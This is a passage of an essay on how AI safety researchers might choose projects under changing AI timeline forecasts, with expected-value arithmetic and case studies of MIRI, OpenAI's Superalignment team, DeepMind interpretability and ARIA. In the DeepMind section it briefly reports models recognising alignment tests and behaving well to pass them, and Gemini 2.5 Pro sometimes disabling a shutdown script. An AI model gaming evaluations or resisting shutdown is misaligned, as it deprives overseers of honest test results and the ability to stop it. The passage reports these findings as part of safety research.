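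Researchers shouldn't disbelieve a new forecast just because earlier ones were reversed. If they can predict that they will change their mind in a particular direction, they should change it now. But waiting can make sense when switching projects takes a lot of work and more evidence is coming soon. With a ten-year median, starting a quick project three months later reduces its chance of being useful in time by less than 2%. With a 14-month median, waiting three months for the next quarterly update reduces that chance by about 14%, which is a substantial loss.

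The reasons for a revision help show how likely it is to last. In April, the AI Futures Project used new measurements from METR and results from three newer models, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of the doubling time for the length of task AI can handle from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. A disappointing model could undo that second change, since it rested on his judgment of one model. In July 2025, Lifland's median had moved two years later, partly because the group corrected its own forecasting model.

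A forecaster's confidence is also a weak guide to whether a forecast will hold. In August 2026 the group reported that its timelines had become only slightly shorter and that it felt somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, Lifland shortened his median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher by about three years. Mowshowitz thinks many of the November revisions were overdue. If so, they are less likely to reverse, but anyone who waited for them had already lost time.

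Most researchers mainly need to decide how much weight to give the new November forecast. The table mixes it with Ord's, as if the two had the same milestone. It assumes a constant yearly chance for each, set so that the November forecast has a median of 14 months and Ord's gives 20% within five years.

| Weight on the November forecast | Five-year project finishes in time | Break-even multiple |
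|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 1.2 |
| 25% | 61% | 1.4 |
| 50% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 75% | 24% | 2.7 |
| 100% | 5% | 11 |

If someone goes from ignoring the November forecast to giving it even odds, the slow project has to be worth about 50% more than before for them to choose it. The required increase becomes very large only if they are almost certain the forecast is right, which is hard to justify when Anthropic redacted so much of the evidence.

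A researcher can also decide in advance which evidence would change their mind. One of Wentworth's commenters, ryan_b, warned against implementing the best current idea just because someone predicted three and a half years ago that AGI was five years away. He suggested checking whether the developments behind that prediction had happened. For the theory of goals, the researcher might note that they would switch if the chance of AI in 2029 passed 56%, and that faster progress on messy research tasks inside AI companies would raise their estimate above that level. Another improvement on well-specified benchmarks would then be no reason to reconsider.

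## What hedging costs a researcher and a field

A researcher who has chosen the theory of goals, and decided in advance what would make them give it up, can still be wrong about when AI will arrive. They could hedge, which means giving up some expected value under the timeline they favour in order to do better if that timeline is wrong. They can do this by dividing their time between a fast project and a slow one, or by choosing a single project that would be useful on both timelines. They could also specialise and rely on other people to cover other timelines, which protects the field but not the specialist's own work.

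### Splitting time between two projects

Suppose a researcher has two years to work before AI might arrive. Progress on the monitoring study will matter only if AI arrives then, and progress on the theory only if it arrives much later. On either project, the researcher spends the first half-year reading, setting up software and learning what has already failed, and produces nothing anyone else can use. After that, each year of work produces one unit of value.

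Two years on one project produce 1.5 units. An even split gives each project one year, half of which goes on preparation, so each produces 0.5 units, a third of what full-time work would produce. The split guarantees 0.5 units whenever AI arrives. But if early and late arrival are equally likely, specialising produces an expected 0.75 units, and more if the odds are uneven and the researcher chooses the project suited to the likelier outcome.

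The result changes if the first months are the most productive, perhaps because the researcher already knows both subjects and each has a few easy results left. If value grows with the square root of the time spent, two years on one project produce 1.41 units and one year produces 1. A researcher who splits the two years evenly therefore gets 71% as much from each project as from working on it full-time. The table gives the expected values, where "one project" means the one that suits the more likely outcome.

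| Chance that AI arrives early | Preparation needed: one project | Preparation needed: even split | Diminishing returns: one project | Diminishing returns: even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 1.35 | 0.50 | 1.27 | 1.00 |

With diminishing returns, the even split beats spending all the time on the likelier outcome until that outcome is about 71% likely. Beyond that, a smaller hedge still helps slightly. At 80%, the best plan spends about six weeks of the two years on the less likely case, which raises the expected value by 3% compared with not hedging.

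Most research probably needs some preparation and then has diminishing returns. If preparation takes half a year and value then grows with the square root of the further time spent, the chance of early arrival must be between 42% and 58% for an even split to be better than committing to one project.

Researchers who are most worried about running out of time lose the largest share of their productive time by splitting it between two projects, because each project needs its own preparation. If preparation takes six months per project, someone with 14 months could do eight months of productive work on one project, or one month on each of two. Over ten years, they could do 9.5 years on one or 4.5 on each, so the loss is proportionally small.

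Doing the projects one after the other is often better than splitting time between them. Two years on the monitoring study followed by two on the theory produce 1.5 units of each, the same as four years of half-time work on both. But the monitoring result is ready after two years, when splitting would have produced only a third of it. The exception is when the theory requires so many sequential steps that starting it two years later matters.

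### One project for both timelines

In the earlier example, the monitoring study was worth 10 if AI arrived in 2029, 4 if it arrived in 2036 and 1 if it arrived in 2046. The theory was worth 0, 8 or 20 for the same dates. A third project, a general procedure for testing whether a trained network has a particular goal, might be worth 7, 7 or 9.

| Probabilities of 2029, 2036, 2046 | Monitoring study | Theory | General procedure |
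|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 7.9 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| 30%, 30%, 40% | 4.6 | 10.4 | 7.8 |

Someone who is sure of the first forecast gives up 9% of their expected value by choosing the general procedure, and someone sure of the last gives up 25%. The middle row is the average of the other two, so it suits a person who trusts both forecasts equally. For them, the general procedure is the best project, so they give up nothing by choosing it.

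A researcher should include their doubts about a forecast in the probabilities before comparing projects. If they then hedge as well, they count the same doubt twice.

A compromise can also be worse than either specialised project. If the general procedure were worth only 5, 5 or 6, its expected value in the middle row would be 5.3, the lowest of the three. A slow project may already be a partial hedge if Vladimir Nesov is right that AI systems could continue it.

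### Why a field should spread its bets

A field can prepare for several possible AI arrival dates without any researcher having to learn two subjects. For example, 100 researchers might all think AI has a 70% chance of arriving early, and each need the same half-year of preparation per subject as before. If each spends 70% of two years on early arrival and the rest on late arrival, they produce 90 units for early arrival and 10 for late arrival. If 70 specialise in early arrival and 30 in late arrival, they produce 105 and 45.

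The best division of researchers depends on how quickly the field's returns diminish. If every doubling of effort is worth the same, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, an extra person's value is proportional to the probability of the case divided by the number of people already working on it. The best division then matches the probabilities. If the two cases have probabilities of 70% and 30%, 100 researchers would split 70 to 30, because 0.7/70 equals 0.3/30. Greater leverage in one case would raise its share. At the best division, the next researcher would do equally well in either group and can decide by personal fit.

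If 90 people were already preparing for early arrival, the next person would add almost four times as much by preparing for late arrival. So a person can have good reason to spend a career preparing for a timeline they think is probably wrong.

Ord recommended this division of labour in his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He compared the problem to a volcano that might erupt within a year or after more than ten. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, and it should start building earthworks to divert the lava in case there is time to finish them. Both jobs need to be done, but different people can do them.

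### When relying on others fails

This only works if other people make different bets. If all 100 researchers read the same forecast of a 70% chance of early arrival and each prepares for the more likely case, nobody prepares for late arrival.

Forecasts also tend to move together because everyone watches the same few models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes one such change in 2025. The new reasoning models were much better at mathematics and coding, but they still could not book a flight or organise an event. A senior staff member at an AI company said that this had lengthened their timelines. By January 2026, many people thought that newer models were already a reason to revise timelines again. If researchers changed projects with every such shift, they would all keep moving in the same direction. Those who gave more weight to their own skills would spread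 across different projects without needing to coordinate.

Skills that go out of date cause a different problem. If someone's knowledge of current models loses half its value every two years, a specialist trained in 2027 will have about 4% of it left by 2036. The field cannot count on that person as a reserve unless they keep learning.

Several bets can also fail at once. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former natural language processing researchers about the arrival of large language models. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that many of the problems researchers were working on disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy said that researchers often lose a project to a competitor, but that they had lost entire types of research to ChatGPT.

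Covering many topics is therefore a poor hedge if they all depend on the same assumption. The Future of Life Institute's *Portfolio approach to AI safety research* (2017) judges a line of research by whether it covers reasonable assumptions that others leave out. Its example is MIRI, whose work was controversial but relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

Researchers also need to know what other people are doing. Jessica Taylor's *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* describes how hard this became at MIRI, where she worked from 2015 to 2017. She recalls that in 2017 a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AI would arrive in 5–15 years, and MIRI's leaders also came to expect it sooner. Much of MIRI's research became secret. Managers told researchers not to ask each other what they were working on, and an executive was supposed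 to connect people with similar projects. Taylor disagreed about timelines, and she says people tried hard to change her mind and discouraged her from publishing a forecast.

This is one person's recollection, and a former colleague has disputed parts of the wider post. The forecast could still be right, since 15 years from 2017 is 2032. But the secrecy would have made it harder for researchers to choose complementary projects, no matter when AI arrived.

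### Whether the field overweights early arrival

Ord's *Broad Timelines* recommends that governments, academics and civil society do more to prepare for early arrival. He thinks professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly against it and may even be betting on it. He is not sure, because the full portfolio of work is hard to know, but he sees many more appeals for work on very short timelines than on long ones.

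Michael Dickens disagreed in the comments. He thought people were working too much on alignment relative to delaying AI, since the sooner AI arrives, the less likely anyone is to solve alignment in time. He also thought people studying the other problems AI could cause mostly assumed they had plenty of time. He had seen "approximately zero" reports on how to solve those problems if AI came soon. His best answer was to pause AI development.

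Ord looks at when work would pay off, whereas Dickens asks whether the plan could succeed if AI came soon. A one-year alignment study is therefore a bet on early arrival by Ord's standard, but gives little protection by Dickens's if solving alignment takes a decade. Dickens's objection gives an alignment researcher a reason to consider working on slowing AI down, but does little to help them choose between the monitoring study and the theory.

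In "Timelines to what?", Trevor Levin was not sure that the field's efforts were far from his leverage-weighted figures, which put 44% of the weight before 2029. Greenblatt wanted most people, or at least most of the field's quality-weighted labour, to focus on short timelines. Putting 60% of that labour into short timelines would meet his condition and leave plenty for the slow projects Ord wants. They may disagree more about how labour is allocated now than about how it should be.

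Delaney suggested that someone analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes towards each timeline. The answer could matter as much as a better forecast. In the example with a 70% chance of early arrival, the next researcher should prepare for late arrival if 90 out of 100 people are already working on early arrival. If only 50 are, work on early arrival is more than twice as valuable as work on late arrival.

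### What people say it has cost them

Levin is on what is now a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree and says he probably won't return. In his worked example, skipping the degree sacrifices little even if work done before 2029 matters no more than later work, which suggests why someone might give one up.

Some people who acted as if there was plenty of time also regret it. *My personal apology to Eliezer Yudkowsky for not working on ASI risk* is by someone who spent a few months studying the risks of superintelligence in 2022 but decided not to work on them. By 2025 they were working on them full time, and thought the three-year delay might become the biggest regret of their life.

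Regretting a choice of project is weak evidence that it was a mistake. Ord lists choosing a plan to minimise regret rather than maximise impact as a common error in thinking about timelines. People imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived just before they finished a long project, but the project could still have been the best choice when they started it.

Exhaustion is a foreseeable cost. Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, writes in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* that skipping sleep might help someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but probably not someone who has a year. She also thinks that when people have no reliable plan, their general abilities are more likely to help than whatever they could gain by sacrificing them. She reports seeing people burn themselves out on fairly random machine-learning internships because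 they thought AI risk required it.

Suppose a researcher could produce 30% more during a year of overwork but would then need six months off. They would gain 0.3 years of work and later lose 0.5. If AI has the same chance of arriving each year, the overwork is worthwhile only if the median arrival date is about a year away or less.

The leader of PauseAI US writes in *Freaking out about x-risk doesn’t help* that a sense of urgency has a less obvious cost, because it makes people switch between short-term, low-impact plans instead of keeping to one that would help more. She suspects some people repeat "3 years" to themselves because they believe they only have to last that long. Her own strategy takes three to six years and is meant to produce benefits throughout.

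A commenter asked whether this meant that nobody should plan for the shortest timelines. She questioned whether the people she had in mind were doing useful work or just panicking. If nothing they could do would work within three years, she said, they should do something that takes longer. Her argument doesn't weaken the case for the monitoring study, which could plausibly help within three years.

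A changed forecast can also be distressing in itself. One contributor to *How have shorter AI timelines been affecting you* sought counselling after their timelines shortened by about 20 years in a few months. They compared the experience to getting a terminal diagnosis. They moved their career into AI and began spending more on quality of life, but kept saving for retirement.

A wrong forecast can damage the whole field's credibility. Ord worries that people will dismiss the case for AI risk if many years pass without the effects they heard about. He also worries that people who expect AI soon will compromise their principles to please the leading companies, a compromise that would be hard to undo if other companies took the lead.

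### Cheaper ways to hedge

Publishing in stages makes a long project less of an all-or-nothing bet. If the median time until AI arrives is three years, a theory that takes six years has a 25% chance of being finished in time. If the researcher pauses after 18 months and spends two months writing a paper that contains a tenth of the theory's value, they finish the theory two months later, but the project's expected value rises from 25% to 28% of the full amount.

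People with short timelines may be especially unwilling to write up their work. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Jacob Hilton of ARC imagines someone who expects AGI within two years thinking, "We can't be standing around writing." That is a reasonable objection to publishing in a slow journal, but a weaker one to posting a short public note, since without one nobody else can continue an unfinished project.

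Funders can use stages too. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started a programme in early 2024 to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields with mathematical guarantees of safety. By November 2025 it had decided not to invest in specialised AI systems that would use the programme's tools. In an interview with ARIA (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected.

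ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* records that the agency moved £18 million from fine-tuning models to other work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the call for proposals in the cancelled area had several phases. Phases let a funder stop before committing the whole budget. Teams that had prepared for the later phases still lost the chance to take part in them, so the phasing probably protected the funder better than the applicants.

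Some skills stay useful even when methods change suddenly. In *First Tragedy, then Parse*, Saphra, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) look back at an earlier wave of large language models, which began in 2005 with machine translation systems. They argue that realistic evaluation is still an open problem and that data still limits many applications. An alignment researcher who learns to design good tests is therefore better protected than one who knows only the quirks of a particular model. Salamon's broader list of robust abilities includes engineering, scientific knowledge and experience of finishing projects with other people.

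A doctorate can teach such skills, but slowly. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* points out that it takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and that students may wait months or years to find out whether a project worked. In *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, Lawsen argues that timelines generally shouldn't decide the matter, but still calls it a mistake to start a PhD without checking whether one could go straight into the work one wants. A prospective student can check by applying for a few jobs first, which takes weeks and could save them years.

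The researcher can also set a review date when they start. For the six-year theory, a natural time is after the first paper, when they will know more about whether the approach works and will lose less by stopping than they would partway through a stage. A fixed date also protects against impulsive changes. *A defence of slowness at the end of the world* gives this protection as a reason to keep planning as if there will be a next year. Between reviews, the researcher can ignore new forecasts unless one meets a condition they set in advance for stopping early.

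## Researchers and groups that changed direction after 2022

Several researchers have explained why they changed direction, though few researchers write down in advance what would make them abandon a project. Shorter timelines are only one possible reason. People also give up slow research because it has produced nothing, because newer models let them run experiments that used to be impossible, or because their employer stops supporting it. One way to separate timelines from the other reasons is to ask whether the change would still have made sense if the person's forecast had stayed the same.

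Most accounts of these changes come from the people who made them, who have an interest in making their decisions look sensible. People who carry on with the same project have less reason to explain themselves, so public statements probably make changes of direction look more common than they are.

### MIRI's turn to policy and communications

MIRI had changed direction several times before 2022. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky concluded this was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy research programme from 2017. In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it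 to keep it as their main focus.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, tells this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) and explains the next change. In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. MIRI planned to explain the danger to a wide audience, mostly to support that aim, and to keep a smaller research portfolio.

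Bourgon gives two main reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it had become more hopeful about governments because the public took the risk more seriously than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote an article for *TIME* calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. Bourgon later attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of doom. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeats both reasons.

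Timelines played a smaller part in MIRI's change of direction. Bourgon writes that MIRI "already had short timelines" before 2023. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some staff more than they had expected, and made them think AGI might need few or no further algorithmic advances. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among MIRI's researchers was that AGI was nine years away.

A nine-year median would not by itself rule out a technical programme. With a constant yearly chance of arrival, research that takes ten years has a 46% chance of finishing in time. If the median had been 15 years, the chance would have been 63%. But MIRI's leaders thought the problem was much harder than that. If it needs 50 years of research, the chance is 2% with the nine-year median and 10% with the 15-year one, so technical work looks like a poor bet either way. Their view of the problem's difficulty therefore matters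 more than the difference between those two forecasts. The two can't be separated completely, because losing hope in a solution "in time" depends on the deadline as well as the difficulty. (Yudkowsky has also said that timelines are too short for agent foundations to make much difference.)

MIRI's history supports this reading. Jessica Taylor recalls that its leaders had already come to expect AI sooner in 2017, the year they started the engineering-heavy programme. Shorter timelines accompanied a new research push in 2017 and a move away from research in 2023, by which time the push had failed and the public had started to listen.

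In a footnote to the update, one MIRI staff member disagreed with the change. They thought research was still MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that over the next one to three years, persuading decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than regulation. They wanted MIRI to do technical work that would support regulation, such as research on safety standards. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would discourage people from doing technical research.

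It is too early to judge the results of MIRI's change of direction. MIRI said that by December 2025 it had about seven people working on communications and a technical governance team that had drafted an international treaty. Yudkowsky and Soares had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Several members of the US Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, though MIRI said it did not know how much action would follow. MIRI was still supporting a small amount of technical alignment research.

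MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that its first fundraiser in six years brought in $3.4 million against a goal of $6 million. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI has since started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and published a memo on the Chinese government's statements about AI governance. These developments show that MIRI can raise money and find an audience for its new work, but they are much weaker evidence about whether governments will agree to a halt.

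A MIRI employee who commented on the 2025 fundraiser thought the older agent foundations work had produced ideas that other researchers still use. They called an ambitious research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it had led to essentially nothing. This is one person's opinion, but a programme can fail even if starting it was a good decision.

### OpenAI's four-year deadline

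Timelines influenced OpenAI's Superalignment team more directly. In July 2023, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced that OpenAI would try to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) gives the deadline as mid-2027. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, who made alignment his main research focus. Members of OpenAI's previous alignment team joined them.

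OpenAI believed that superintelligence could arrive "this decade" and admitted that it had no way to control it. The company gave itself four years, until mid-2027, to find a solution. This was a deadline for the research, not a forecast of when superintelligence would arrive. If superintelligence came at the end of 2029, meeting the deadline would leave about two and a half years to put the solution into practice. OpenAI was very uncertain about the pace of progress and chose to prepare for superintelligence rather than AGI because superintelligence was the harder target.

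The deadline also affected the plan. The team intended to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a person and run many copies of it to do the rest of the work. To align that first system, people would use AI to help supervise other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to check whether their methods detected the misalignment. People would not have to finish the theory themselves, but they would need to be able to trust the system that did.

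The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly when he left that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His explanation doesn't suggest that he had come to expect superintelligence to arrive later or had lost faith in automating alignment research. He then joined Anthropic to continue similar research.

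OpenAI had promised the team's work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune (2024) that the company never allocated this. Even if it had, the promised amount was fixed, so it would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company acquired more computing power. If the total had doubled every year, for example, that share would have fallen to little more than 1% by mid-2027.

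The team did produce research in its ten months, publishing a paper in December 2023 on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its agents had outperformed people on the same kind of problem. Those agents, and the ones Chen and colleagues tested, are early versions of the automated researcher the team wanted. But the original goal is still far off with about half a year left, since Anthropic's tests still failed to detect severe misalignment in 2026.

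For an individual, the lesson is more about how long a project takes to produce results than about forecasts. A project that depends on a company's computing power can fail because the company changes its priorities, even if the researchers are right about when AI will arrive. If there is a 20% chance each year that this happens and ends the project, a four-year project has only a 41% chance of keeping its support to the end. The arrival of AI is a smaller threat. If the yearly chance of arrival is constant and the median is five years, the project has a 57% chance of finishing before AI arrives.

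### Pragmatic interpretability at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim for a nearly complete understanding of how a neural network works, an approach it calls ambitious reverse-engineering. During 2025 it switched to solving particular safety problems on current models. The team explained its reasons in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, and its leader, Neel Nanda, presented the change shortly afterwards in a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

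One reason was disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, which the team worked on for much of 2024. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds a model's activations from a few of them at a time. The researchers hoped that each pattern would stand for one concept. They measured progress by how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations with a given number of patterns. Accuracy improved, but they could not tell how much the improvement mattered because they did not know how much error was acceptable.

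The team learned more when they tested sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built from the patterns the autoencoders found would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge also went poorly. Sparse autoencoders did help them discover things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it has information about. The team decided this did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them.

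More capable models also gave researchers new things to study. Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misalignment rate in alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts to find a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Researchers could not have done the experiment properly on earlier models, which rarely showed this behaviour.

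Each of the team's projects now needs a test that would show whether it is helping. For exploratory work, the researchers aim to find out within two weeks whether an idea is promising. They also try simple methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down, so they read its chain of thought and found confusion about which instruction took priority. After they added a sentence giving shutdown priority, the model always complied.

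The team discusses timelines but says its argument does not depend on them. It thinks AGI is likely enough to arrive in two to five years that it especially values work that would be useful within that period. It also believes that research with quick feedback makes faster progress, "even if AGI is 20 years away", and says either point alone is enough to support some of its approach. The team does not give a shorter forecast as the reason for the change.

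The second reason could be enough by itself. Suppose that one idea in twenty is promising and that it takes two weeks to tell whether an idea is. A researcher who drops each unpromising idea after two weeks has a 74% chance of finding at least one promising idea in a year, while one who spends six months on each idea has a 10% chance. These figures don't depend on the researcher's median estimate of when AI will arrive, as long as it does not arrive during that year.

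But some good ideas do not look promising after two weeks. A commenter on the post argued that it is nearly impossible to foresee how the most important discoveries will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories, particularly if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the related objection that researchers should either commit to understanding the machine or admit that they are trying to improve a metric.

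The team accepts part of this. Its members disagree about how much curiosity-driven research to do, but they want some of the field to continue it. They also say they can't rule out that reverse-engineering would work with more time. They claim that an additional researcher would probably do more good on a practical problem, because many interpretability researchers already prefer basic science. This argument depends on practical problems being neglected, so it would be weaker if most of the field followed the team's advice.

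The new approach has had some early success. By January 2026, Google DeepMind had put probes into Gemini, and these are the kind of practical tool the team now favours. The team also examined records of Gemini 3 Pro's training and found signs that the model sometimes detected that it was being tested. But after one year, a project chosen for quick results will usually look better than one that needs ten, so these results don't show whether ambitious reverse-engineering would eventually have succeeded.

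### When faster progress favours the theory

Britain's research agency ARIA changed its Safeguarded AI programme because AI was advancing quickly, but it kept the most theoretical part. ARIA originally described three parts. One group would build a mathematical language for describing the world and checking proofs about it. Another would train specialised AI systems to use that language. A third would apply the results to real problems, using a "gatekeeper" AI to check other AI systems' actions and provide safety guarantees like those for passenger aircraft.

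ARIA dropped the specialised systems from its programme in 2025. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, still believed in its vision but thought it would be more useful to extend the mathematical tools, because general-purpose models might soon be able to do the specialised systems' job. ARIA has since narrowed the programme to these tools and their use in cybersecurity, and Dalrymple is now an adviser to it.

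This is the clearest case here of people changing their plans because AI progressed faster than they expected. Dalrymple was concerned that part of the work would become unnecessary, whereas the usual argument is that faster progress leaves too little time for slow work. A near-term project can become unnecessary as easily as a long one. If a researcher spent 2027 training a small model to check proofs, and a general model could check them better by the end of the year, the project would be worth little even if it finished on schedule.

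The change also gives some support to Vladimir Nesov's argument for leaving unfinished theory to AI systems. ARIA decided to build the mathematical tools and let other people's models use them. The programme has not yet shown that frontier models using its tools can provide the guarantees it wanted.

### Researchers who kept foundational programmes

Some researchers continued with foundational work as forecasts grew shorter. John Wentworth outlined his programme in *The Plan* in December 2021. His median forecast at the time was "maybe 10-15 years", and he gave the plan a better than even chance of working in time.

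That forecast works out to a date between 2031 and 2036, and his main guess in 2024 was still around 2034. His main estimate seems to have hardly moved, though the milestones may not be identical. But by 2024 he also saw a serious possibility that AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027.

Wentworth's plan changed in the meantime, though for other reasons. In 2021, he wanted to resolve basic confusions about agency and then build an AI that would learn human values. In *The Plan* (2023), he hoped instead to find a suitable goal among an AI's own concepts. His theory of natural latents then solved an approximation problem that had been holding him back, so in 2024 he turned to making the theory work in practice, hoping eventually to build a product people would use. His 2025 update describes a plan that has not changed much in recent years.

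Wentworth never depended on long timelines. His decision to continue fits his 18-month test and his view that good foundational work produces useful results along the way.

Paul Christiano moved towards theory when many forecasts were getting shorter. He founded ARC in 2021, left in 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government, and returned to run ARC in 2026. He argues that people may need theory as a backup if existing methods fail, and this argument does not require long timelines.

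He also thinks ARC might find out within a year if its approach is failing, so a researcher who joins would not necessarily work for five years on something unlikely to succeed. If they could tell after one year that the approach had failed, and then switched to a monitoring study, they would lose about one year of work. That is still a large loss for someone who agrees with Christiano that AI systems might take over within 6–12 months.

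*My AGI safety research* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) describes a third programme that has continued. Byrnes studies how to align AI that learns similarly to the human brain, and his main concern has been the same since 2019. He expects such a system to be more like the agents that learned to play Atari and Go in the 2010s than like today's language models.

Byrnes changed projects in 2025 but stayed within the same research programme. He had spent 2024 studying the neuroscience of human social instincts and thought further work on it would bring diminishing returns, so he turned to the alignment problem itself, which he found much harder. He has two general ideas for a solution, both with severe problems that may be impossible to fix, and he planned to keep working on the problem in 2026.

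Byrnes does not give timelines as a reason for staying or for changing tasks. His expectation about what form AI will take matters more. If the first dangerous AI will not be a language model, rapid progress in language models is weaker evidence of how long he has, though it is still relevant because language models might help someone invent the kind of AI he worries about. He also doubts that companies will ever face immediate commercial pressure to do the most important alignment research, which gives him a reason to do it even if they are hiring many safety researchers.

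*My research agenda and work* is by a researcher who spent about 23 years in computational cognitive neuroscience, which uses computer models to study the brain. They now use that experience to predict how companies might add human-like abilities to language models and how those systems might fail. They look for solutions that developers could realistically use "even if timelines are short and work is rushed". Byrnes has a similar background but made a different choice, which suggests that people can use similar skills on quite different schedules, depending on what kind of AI they expect.

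Alex Altair, who works on agent foundations, gives a more personal reason in *My research agenda in agent foundations*. He thinks an additional person would generally do more good by slowing down AI than by joining his field, but he continues partly because he is comparatively good at theory. These views are consistent if his advantage is large enough. For example, if an average person would do twice as much good by slowing down AI as by working on agent foundations, someone three times as productive at theory as at policy work would still do more good in agent foundations.

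### When forecasts lengthened

Public examples of the opposite change are scarce. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland lengthened their timelines by about three years during 2025. Lifland did so partly because their group corrected its forecasting model. They are mainly forecasters, so their experience is only indirect evidence about how alignment researchers would react.

They continued to improve their forecasts rather than respond by taking up slower research, and they published a new model of timelines and takeoff in December 2025. Their timelines had shortened again by the time they released Plan A in July 2026. Their group then proposed regulations for AI companies in the United States, and one of its members testified to a Senate subcommittee in September.

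*Introducing Plan A* mentions that the plan was originally due earlier, so the group probably began at least some of the work before its timelines shortened in April. The shorter forecasts therefore may not fully explain its move into policy. Both forecasters had also given substantial probability to early arrival throughout. A plan for that case was worth writing whether the median was 2028 or 2031, especially if few other people were writing one.

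## What the field's output shows about the effect of timelines

A count of everything the field publishes would include researchers who carried on as before, as well as those who changed direction and explained why. The closest thing to such a count is a series of annual reviews of technical AI safety. The third edition, produced by the research consultancy Arb Research, covers the year to 30 November 2025.

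### What the reviews counted

Each edition sorts papers and blog posts into research agendas, which are groups of work with similar methods or aims. The 2023 edition had about 200 links, the 2024 edition about 300 and the 2025 edition about 800. The jump in 2025 is a poor measure of how much research grew. Arb Research thinks the field grows by about 20% a year, which would turn 300 links into 360. Much of the remaining increase probably comes from a more thorough search. The reviewers collected more than 3,000 candidate links, had a language model filter and sort them, and then went through the results by hand.

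The table adds up the number of outputs that Arb Research listed under each agenda in 2025.

| Area | Outputs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling or understanding models' behaviour, mostly without looking inside them | 222 | 29% |
| Interpretability | 202 | 26% |
| Evaluations and attempts to break models' safeguards | 183 | 24% |
| Theory | 65 | 8% |
| Systems of many AIs and people | 62 | 8% |
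| Using AI to supervise or explain AI | 25 | 3% |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 13 | 2% |

The total of 772 excludes a separate list of 54 outputs by AI companies. Some papers appear under more than one agenda, so the shares are approximate.

Theory is a small part of what the field publishes. The theoretical agendas that Kosoy, Wentworth and ARC work on had 21 outputs in total. Emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in general, had 17 alone, although Arb Research describes it as a new agenda.

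However, these categories do not separate near-term from foundational research. The interpretability category has 77 outputs on reverse-engineering networks and on sparse coding, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. If all 77 count as foundational, the foundational share rises from 8% to 18%.

Counting papers also understates the number of people who work on slow projects. If theorists published a quarter as often as everyone else, for example, their 8% of the outputs would come from about 27% of researchers. Arb Research also says it mostly captures work on problems people can already write a paper about, so a theorist in the third year of looking for a definition might not appear at all.

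The reviewers' use of language models introduced some errors. A commenter on the *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* found that three outputs listed for their own group had correct links but made-up titles, and that a listed critique did not exist. Because the links were correct, the count of that group's outputs was probably right, but the commenter could not tell how many other entries had similar problems.

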